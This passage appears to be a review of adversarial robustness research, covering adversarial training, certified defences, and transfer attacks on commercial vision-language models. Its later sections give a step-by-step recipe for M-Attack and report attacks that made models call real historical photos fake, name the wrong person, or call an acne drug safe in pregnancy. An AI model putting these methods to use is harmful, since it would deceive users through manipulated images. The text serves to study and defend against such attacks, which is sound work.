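where f(x) is the network's output and x′ is any allowed version of the image. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and the altered image, whatever the label, which pushes the boundary away from the image. It needs no label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled pictures. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy, because the difference is smallest at the clean image itself and the gradient there is zero.

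The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the designer gives up. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested each model with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On MNIST, the same change in β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because telling digits apart is an easier task.

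With a larger network and β = 6, clean accuracy was 84.92% and robust accuracy was 56.61%. Using 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%, which suggests that PGD had converged. But AutoAttack, which also uses other losses, lowers it to 53.08%. The network misclassifies 15.08% of images without any attack, and AutoAttack causes it to misclassify a further 31.84%. The paper also lists a Carlini-Wagner attack that left accuracy at 81.24%, so a test with that attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness by 28 points.

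TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the attackers saw only labels. But according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, Li and colleagues later found that TRADES masks gradients under some settings, a problem it shares with weaker defences.

### Millions of generated images

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, robust accuracy on the test set peaks early in training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. More training images help a great deal, and a diffusion model can generate them.

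Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. They then used TRADES to train classifiers on a mix of its images and the real ones. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for one mid-sized network, at its best point in training and at the end.

| Generated images | Best | End of training |
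|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 500,000 generated images, this network no longer overfits, and adding more images helps it little. It still benefits from longer training, and reached 67.31% with 20 million images and six times as many passes. A larger network trained on 50 million images reached 70.69%.

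Picture quality mattered too. When Wang and colleagues stopped the diffusion model after five steps, its pictures were poor and the network reached 57.78%. With 20 steps, the network reached 63.35%. The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, so it couldn't add information that they lacked. Its pictures probably help because they stop the network from memorising its training set.

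The best results on RobustBench show the field's progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy here means the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced a model.

| Year | Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Much larger network | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Same size, with extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
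| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robustness, to about one point below that of the leaderboard's undefended network, which scores 94.78%. The best undefended networks score close to 100%, so robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy.

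Robustness is much lower on harder datasets. The best networks of Wang and colleagues kept 42.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 and 31.30% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. On full ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, AutoAttack still fooled the most resistant model in Djilani's comparison about a quarter of the time.

### Scaling laws and the cost of going further

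The last row of the table comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their network was still first in an archived copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. It may have stayed first partly because few people update the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much robustness reduces clean accuracy, counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard, none from after 2024.

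Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a small, well-studied problem was still unsolved. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. If the generated images matched real ones perfectly, it would be

loss ≈ 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Doubling the size of the network removes only about 15% of the first term, and doubling the data removes about 15% of the second. The 0.48 never goes away. In their data, accuracy under attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8%. With pictures from the best generator they had, the constant rises to about 0.56, and even an unlimited network with unlimited data would level off near 84%.

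The formula implied that the 2023 network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

Further gains seem to require far more computation. Each training update with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the record network took roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure means little, and it assumes that the training method stays the same. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent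 gains from a change to this method, in which the classifier learns to match a diffusion model's internal features as well as training on its pictures. Still, the estimate is a good reason to doubt that larger versions of today's method will solve the problem.

### When the attack changes what people see

Under AutoAttack, the record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, and later the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. If the three people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

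Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fit their label. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, looked like a dog after the attack. Because the attack also changed what people see in such images, they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They appear when the attacked network is robust, probably because it relies on the features that people use, so the attack has to alter those features to succeed.

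The scaling formula and the human study therefore both suggest a ceiling near 90%. But the formula's limit lies far outside the range of the experiments, and the human study tested only three colleagues. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so perhaps three points of their shortfall come from pictures that were already hard to label. The perturbations were designed to fool the network, and ones designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

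A network could in principle exceed even a firm human limit by recovering the original label from traces that people can't see, as long as no two pictures with different labels lie within 16/255 of each other. But it would then answer "horse" for a picture in which everyone sees a dog, and it's hard to see why anyone would want that. It is better to drop the 727 images. The network then scores 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Most of the gap remains because people could read most of the images that fooled the network.

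### Why proofs about networks are usually weak

All these figures are upper bounds. Only a certificate gives a lower bound.

The most direct kind uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change. If no logit can change by more than L for each unit of ℓ2 change in the image, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most 2L per unit, so the prediction cannot change within a radius of gap / 2L. Nearly every standard network has such a constant, apart from those with attention layers. However, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Multiplying the layers' separate limits, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet, usually gives a value that is far too high. They got 790,000, which certifies a radius of about 0.000006 when the logit gap is 10. Changing one pixel value by a single step moves the image by 0.004.

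Designers can instead train a network so that its robustness is easy to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

### Randomised smoothing

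Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network altogether. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

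R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud. Suppose the network answers "dog" for 90% of the cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. With 90% of the cloud on the "dog" side, that boundary lies 1.28σ, or 0.32, from the picture. A move of 0.32 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and splits the vote evenly, so any shorter move leaves "dog" in the majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other network with the same probabilities can do worse, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the network.

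The proof works for a network of any size or design, which made this the first kind of certificate to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and they certified a sample of 500. The table gives the best noise level for each radius.

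| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Sampling also caps the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the cap at this confidence is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. A larger σ raises the cap, but the added noise hides more of the image.

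Classifying a picture without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by altering a picture to bring the vote closer to even, so that the classifier gives no answer.

These radii are small. An attack that moves every value of a 224×224 colour picture by the usual 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, allows each value to move by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. Even a radius of 3.0, which Cohen and colleagues certified for 12% of pictures, allows about two steps. The certificates therefore don't cover the standard ImageNet attack, but they do rule out every attack within their radius, including those not yet invented.

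### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on noisy ones. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise in a single step. This resembles DiffPure, but Cohen's proof applies because the method takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. Denoising also lets the defender use a powerful pretrained classifier.

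The weak point is the denoiser. It estimates the noise and subtracts it, so what reaches the classifier is

x + σ · (actual noise − estimated noise).

Any error in the estimate leaves a distorted picture unlike the ones the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used a PGD-like procedure to search for the noise that produces the most confusing distortions, then trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. They report the best certified ℓ2 accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

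The evidence is limited because certification takes a lot of computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested its method with a classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, but certified only 250 images. With a sample that small, a certified accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that is nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 81.0% at a radius of 3.0 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values. The best earlier method in its comparison had 29.2%. These figures need caution because the method calculates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network, which doesn't by itself provide the true lower limit on p_A that Cohen's proof requires.

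Lipschitz certificates have improved as well. A designer can fix the Lipschitz constant L at 1 by restricting every layer so that it never amplifies a change. The certificate can then be computed exactly from the logits without sampling, which takes much less computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks, but that radius is still only a sixth of the ℓ2 length of the standard ℓ∞ attack.

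### Changes that the training did not include

Adversarial training and certificates both protect against the kind of change the designer chose, and often against little else. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 concentrated on a single pixel value is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and even perfect robustness within that limit would guarantee robustness only to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.031. Wang and colleagues accordingly trained separate networks for the two norms, so their 84.86% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and their 70.69% under ℓ∞ come from different networks.

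Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with ℓ2 attacks and found good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. But they said that changes of this size could confuse people, and Goodfellow's images of a 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart. It seems more likely that PGD missed adversarial examples than that the network was so robust.

A Gaussian smoothing certificate covers only perturbations within an ℓ2 ball. The small rotations and shifts that Sharif and colleagues measured lie far outside that ball, even when its radius is 3, so the certificate gives no guarantee against them.

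Designers can train on several kinds of change at once, but they have to think of each kind in advance. *Auto-ART* describes a newer goal, continual adaptive robustness, in which a defence keeps adapting as new types of attack appear, though a new type may still work until the defence has adapted to it.

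## 2023 to 2026: steering what large vision-language models describe

In 2017, the Show-and-Fool attack needed the weights of the whole captioner to control the caption. Since 2023, attackers have steered what commercial vision-language models write about an image without access to their weights, by crafting the image against public image encoders. Reported success rates range from almost zero to 95%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count a success.

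### How the models read an image

A large vision-language model has three parts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole model as

y = L(M(f(I)), T).

The vision encoder f cuts the picture I into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The projector M converts these embeddings into the form in which the language model L receives words. The language model then uses them and the user's prompt T to write the answer y. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds of projector. LLaVA, an open model, passes the patch embeddings through a small network. BLIP-2 uses a set of learned queries to extract information from the patches.

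Many of these models use the image encoder from CLIP, which was trained together with a text encoder so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. One common version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224×224 picture into 196 patches and summarizes the whole picture in 512 numbers. Because of this training, the summary reflects the sort of thing a caption would mention.

The language model receives the picture only through the encoder. If an altered photograph of a dog produces the same embeddings as a photograph of a stop sign, the language model cannot tell them apart. Chaturvedi and Garain used this idea against captioners in 2019 by matching the encoder's features.

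In 2017, attacks on the labels predicted by a captioner's image encoder mostly failed to change its captions, probably because the attacks left the encoder's features largely unchanged. An embedding attack changes those features directly.

### Pulling one embedding towards another

The attacker chooses a source picture to alter, a target picture whose description the model should give, and k public encoders as surrogates. The attack then solves

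maximise cos(f₁(x), f₁(x_target)) + … + cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x_target)),

where no value of x may differ from the source by more than ε. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. PGD can solve this in the usual way. The attacker can also replace the target picture with a phrase, using CLIP's text encoder to get its embedding. The commercial model plays no part until the attacker uploads the finished picture.

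Zhang and colleagues point out that for the attack to transfer, the perturbation must change the embeddings in the victim's own encoder, and that change must survive the projector and the language model. Either step can fail. For pairs of models, they took the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The score was 0.16 for SigLIP (another public encoder) and a large CLIP model, and 0.10 for SigLIP and a smaller CLIP model. Two random choices of 20% would score about 0.11, so these encoders rely on largely different parts of a picture. An attack fitted closely to one of them is therefore likely to fail on another.

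### AttackVLM and M-Attack

Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced AttackVLM in 2023. Using public encoders, they altered images to match either a target picture or a target text, and found that matching the picture transferred better to other models. The attack could steer open models such as LLaVA, but commercial models were much harder to steer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. In failed attacks by AttackVLM and two other methods, the perturbations looked like evenly spread noise with no clear shapes. The models' replies often suggested that something was wrong with the image but did not describe the target. Depending on the attack, 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's replies and 45% to 76% of Gemini's were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract".

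Their own method, M-Attack, adds random crops:

1. Cut a random crop from the altered picture, keeping at least half its area, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Do the same to the target picture, or use it whole.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two in each of three CLIP encoders, and average the results.
4. Change the pixels by a small step that raises the average, staying within ε = 16/255.
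5. Repeat with new crops, 300 times in all.

Every crop has to resemble the target on its own, so the attack must put recognisable details in many parts of the picture. Without the crops, the altered pictures came closest to the target in the surrogates' embeddings but transferred worst, which is consistent with overfitting to the surrogates. Random resizing had helped attacks on classifiers for a similar reason.

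The surrogate ensemble is just as important. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) reran M-Attack with a single CLIP encoder, and it succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

With all three encoders, Li and colleagues reported success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The "over 90%" in the paper's full title holds only for these OpenAI models. The attack succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 2.0, 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7.

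### Matching the parts of a picture

M-Attack compares one summary embedding per crop. FOA-Attack, introduced by Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, also compares the patches. It groups each picture's patch embeddings into three or five clusters, then looks for the way to pair the altered picture's clusters with the target's that gives the smallest total distance. The distance between two clusters is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

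Suppose each picture has two clusters, and the target's are "dog" and "grass". The altered picture's first cluster costs 0.2 to pair with "dog" and 0.9 with "grass", and its second costs 0.7 and 0.4. Pairing the first with "dog" and the second with "grass" costs 0.3 on average, while the opposite pairing costs 0.8. The attack adopts the cheaper pairing and changes the pixels to lower its cost further. (The actual method, optimal transport, can also split a cluster between several partners.)

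Yuan and colleagues kept this pairing but applied it to the components of the patch embeddings that vary most sharply from patch to patch. Their method, FRA-Attack, also smooths the gradient before each step, because they think the gradient's fine detail comes from quirks of the surrogate models.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA-Attack to produce IAU-FOA, which has the strongest results so far. IAU-FOA uses five surrogates, two of them from outside the CLIP family. It gives less weight to clusters without a good match, so the attack no longer has to pair, say, a patch of sky with something unrelated. At each step it also averages the gradient over five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance. Removing these copies lowered the average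 success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the cluster matching lowered it to 69.2%.

The evidence for another component, adjusting each surrogate's weight during the attack, is weaker. FOA-Attack (2025) gives more weight to surrogates on which progress is slow, while IAU-FOA (2026) does the opposite and favors those on which similarity has just risen most. Each paper reports that its rule helps. In the 2026 test, however, random weights also did slightly better than equal ones (81.7% against 80.0%), so part of the reported gain may be chance.

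In August 2026, the IAU-FOA team tested five recent commercial models, each on 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures. They compared their attack with M-Attack-V2, which refines M-Attack, and with MPCAttack, which combines several kinds of image and text features.

| Target model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
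| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

These five models are a fairer test than the six in the paper's main comparison, where IAU-FOA averaged 75.0%, because the team chose the attack's settings by trying them on those six. Even so, an attacker with no access to the five models could make most of them describe the chosen picture, by the paper's definition of success. These results may not carry over to models released since August.

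### What counts as a success

A picture can be described correctly in many ways, so all these teams use a language model as a judge. The attacked model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and the judge scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score passes a threshold.

Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme. Only scores of 0.5 or higher require the main subject to match, and most later papers use 0.5 as their threshold. In 2025, Jia and colleagues scored both attacks on GPT-4o at five thresholds, using 1,000 pairs of pictures.

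| Threshold | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 38.8% | 57.9% |
| 0.8 | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 11.2% |

The same altered pictures can therefore give a success rate of 87% or 5%, depending on the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph would often score below it. But 0.3 is too lenient, at least for some models. When Yuan and colleagues tested three older attacks on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the attacks counted as successful 54% to 68% of the time at 0.3. The same attacks almost always failed on the other commercial and open models in the comparison, so Gemma's descriptions probably scored above 0.3 for some reason other than the attacks. At 0.5, the success rates on Gemma fell to between 11% and 16%.

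The keyword matching rate is meant to depend less on a judge's overall impression. Li and colleagues labelled each target picture by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and used GPT-4o to check which appeared in the model's description of the altered picture. They reported three versions of the rate, which require the description to match at least one keyword, more than half, or all of them.

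| Attack and model | At least one | More than half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | 92% | 76% | 27% |

The attack that succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o by the judge's score put all the keywords into the description only 13% of the time. An attacker therefore has a good chance of getting the model to mention a cake, but usually can't make it describe the whole intended scene. Matching a single keyword is also weak evidence of success, because a common word such as "man" could fit the source picture too. In 2017, Show-and-Fool required its keyword attacks to place every keyword in the caption, and they did so at least 95% of the time, though they used the captioner's weights.

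Results for the same attack can also differ widely between papers. Li and colleagues measured a 2% success rate for AttackVLM on GPT-4o with one of the CLIP surrogates, while Jia and colleagues measured 69.9% with the same surrogate, budget and threshold. Different pictures can hardly explain a gap that large, so the two teams must have run the attack differently. Comparisons with older attacks in this literature therefore deserve caution.

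### Why 95% became 22%

By 2026, M-Attack looked much weaker, scoring between 21.9% on GPT-5.4 and 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 in the main IAU-FOA comparison. The papers changed several things at once, but enough of them reran M-Attack to roughly separate the effects. The rows below come, in order, from Li's team, Jia's 2025 paper (two rows), Yuan's team and Jia's 2026 paper.

| Target model | Picture pairs | Threshold | Surrogates | Success |
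|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 21.9% |

The newer model accounts for about half of the 73-point drop, and the stricter threshold for a little over a third. Changing the surrogates made almost no difference, and the judge's scoring instructions stayed the same. The split is approximate because the papers also differ in smaller ways, such as the optimiser and prompt wording.

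The larger set of pictures accounts for about eight points, and Jia and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs and 75.0% on the same models with 1,000. The 100 pairs were probably just easier, since M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also scored about ten points higher on them, which tuning IAU-FOA on those pairs would not explain.

More capable models are not necessarily more robust. GPT-5.4 is much harder to steer than GPT-4o was, but Claude models have become easier to steer. With the same three surrogates and a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack's success rate was 8.9% on Claude 3.7 and 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't tell why, because the companies don't publish the details of their vision encoders. A newer encoder may resemble CLIP more or detect faint shapes better.

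Reasoning before answering doesn't protect models much either. Yuan and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded 23.0% of the time on GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and 23.4% with it off. On Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded 45.6% and 49.2% of the time. This is probably because the attack changes the embeddings before the model starts to reason about them.

### Is a change of 16/255 visible?

All these comparisons use a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet classifiers. M-Attack's perturbations have a root-mean-square size of 0.036, or about nine grey levels per value. That is about 17 times the average for Show-and-Fool's exact captions. In the 2026 study that introduced M-Attack-V2, participants flagged 42% of images altered at this budget, which casts doubt on papers' frequent description of the results as imperceptible.

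Smaller budgets make the attacks far less effective. The table compares M-Attack's results on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3 with FRA-Attack's average across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at a threshold of 0.5.

| Budget | M-Attack, GPT-4o | FRA-Attack, three 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | | 80.0% |

At 4/255, the standard perturbation budget for classifiers, an attacker without access to a 2026 model would nearly always fail to make it describe the target. This failure is a limit of transfer attacks. It doesn't measure the models' true robustness, because nobody outside the companies can run a white-box attack on them.

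The perturbations that transfer best also tend to contain faint shapes from the target picture. If a person can see a faint cake in a photograph of a street, a model that mentions a cake is not entirely wrong. Most people would still say the photograph shows a street, so it meets the usual definition of an adversarial example, but less clearly than the panda image did.

### False verdicts on real photographs

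*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could use such pictures to deceive a user who asks a model about one and believes the answer. The model answers according to what its encoder passed on, but that no longer matches what the user sees. The user then trusts the attacker's falsehood because it comes from the model.

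They deliberately used an old method, plain PGD, on several CLIP encoders, with random changes to the picture at each step. They ran it for 15,000 steps, usually with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In one experiment, they altered eight photographs of well-known historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of September 11, to match CLIP's embedding of the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models five times each whether the event in the picture was real.

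| Model | Called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

The paper says every model except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen was fooled in slightly under half. The main results also omit the rates for unaltered photographs and for photographs with random noise of the same size, which is a more serious problem. In one of the paper's examples, the model replied that the image "appears altered / synthetic". The file had been altered, although the moon landing was real. Some of these answers may therefore be reactions to visible tampering rather than to the phrase "fake news". A user who asked whether the event happened would be misled either way.

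The identity experiment has a clearer measure of success. Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one to match each of the other nine, making 90 pictures. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people, so the test covered four other models. The models tested named the attacker's chosen person in 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) of cases, and failed to name the real person in 84.4% to 95.6%. Hiding someone's identity was therefore much easier than passing them off as a specific other person, just as untargeted attacks on classifiers are easier than targeted ones.

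These rates at 8/255 look high compared with FRA-Attack's 28.3%. The extra steps are probably not the main reason, since FRA-Attack gained only about two points at 16/255 when its steps rose from 300 to 500. The goals are also narrower, because the attack can succeed if the model calls an event fake or names a face, without describing a whole target scene.

Other results come from one or two pictures each. One attack altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five models then called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. In a shopping test, all the models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but they all chose the $50 watch after its picture was altered to match a Rolex.

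Models read printed text well, so the attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 on the drug packages. When the team altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested, so they had to alter the text as well. Longer answers can reveal the attack. When asked an open question about an altered picture of the painkiller Tylenol, Grok 4.2 warned against taking it in pregnancy but also mentioned Roaccutane, a clue that disappeared when the prompt asked for a single sentence.

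Even with perfect control of the encoder's output, an attacker cannot make a model state some falsehoods. If a user asks a model with web access who died today, no picture will make it name a living person. The attacker can get around this by showing users an image of a headline about a dead billionaire, altered so that its encoding matches that of a photograph of Elon Musk, and asking the model only "who is it?" But the attacker must then control the question as well as the picture.

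### Would a real attacker bother?

Researchers have doubted for years that small perturbations matter in practice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real security problems in which an attacker must keep a change too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Attackers can usually choose any input that has the effect they want; for example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it down.

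Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a related argument in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos, instead of optimised perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues have a good answer to the first doubt, which is whether an attacker needs the change to go unnoticed. When a user asks a model to check a famous photograph, the altered picture must still look like that photograph, or the false verdict is worthless to the attacker. The answer is weaker for shopping, because a dishonest seller can retouch a product photograph or lie in the description without computing an adversarial change from gradients.

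The evidence still favours the sceptics on the second doubt. The 2026 experiments show that the attacks work on deployed products, but not that anyone uses them, and the paper refers to attacks that may "start appearing in the wild". Posting a false claim is still easier than optimising a picture to support it. But computing the gradients now takes little time. Jia and colleagues reported in 2025 that M-Attack took 90 minutes for 100 pictures, or less than a minute each. The encoders are free, and an attacker can try several versions on a private account and post only the one that works, so a success rate of 22% is high enough for someone who needs a single success.

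### Filters and robust encoders

The simplest defence is to process every picture before the model receives it. In 2026, Jia and colleagues tested six such filters on 100 pairs of pictures and averaged the results over six commercial models.

| Filter | Success of IAU-FOA |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
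| ComDefend, a learned compressor | 61.8% |
| Median of each 3×3 block | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purifier | 58.7% |

None of these defences stops the attack, even though the attacker had not accounted for them. An adaptive attacker would include the filter in the optimisation, as Carlini and Wagner did with blurring in 2017. Testing against only one attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the FOA-Attack paper's tests on GPT-4o, ComDefend kept M-Attack's success rate below 10%, but FOA-Attack still succeeded 61% of the time.

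A more promising approach is to make the encoder itself robust. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder. They trained a copy, f_new, to

minimise the average over images of [ maximum over δ of ‖f_new(x + δ) − f_old(x)‖₂² ],

where f_old is the original encoder. The attacked picture must keep the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. This needs no labels, and because clean embeddings stay close to the old ones, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the projector or the language model.

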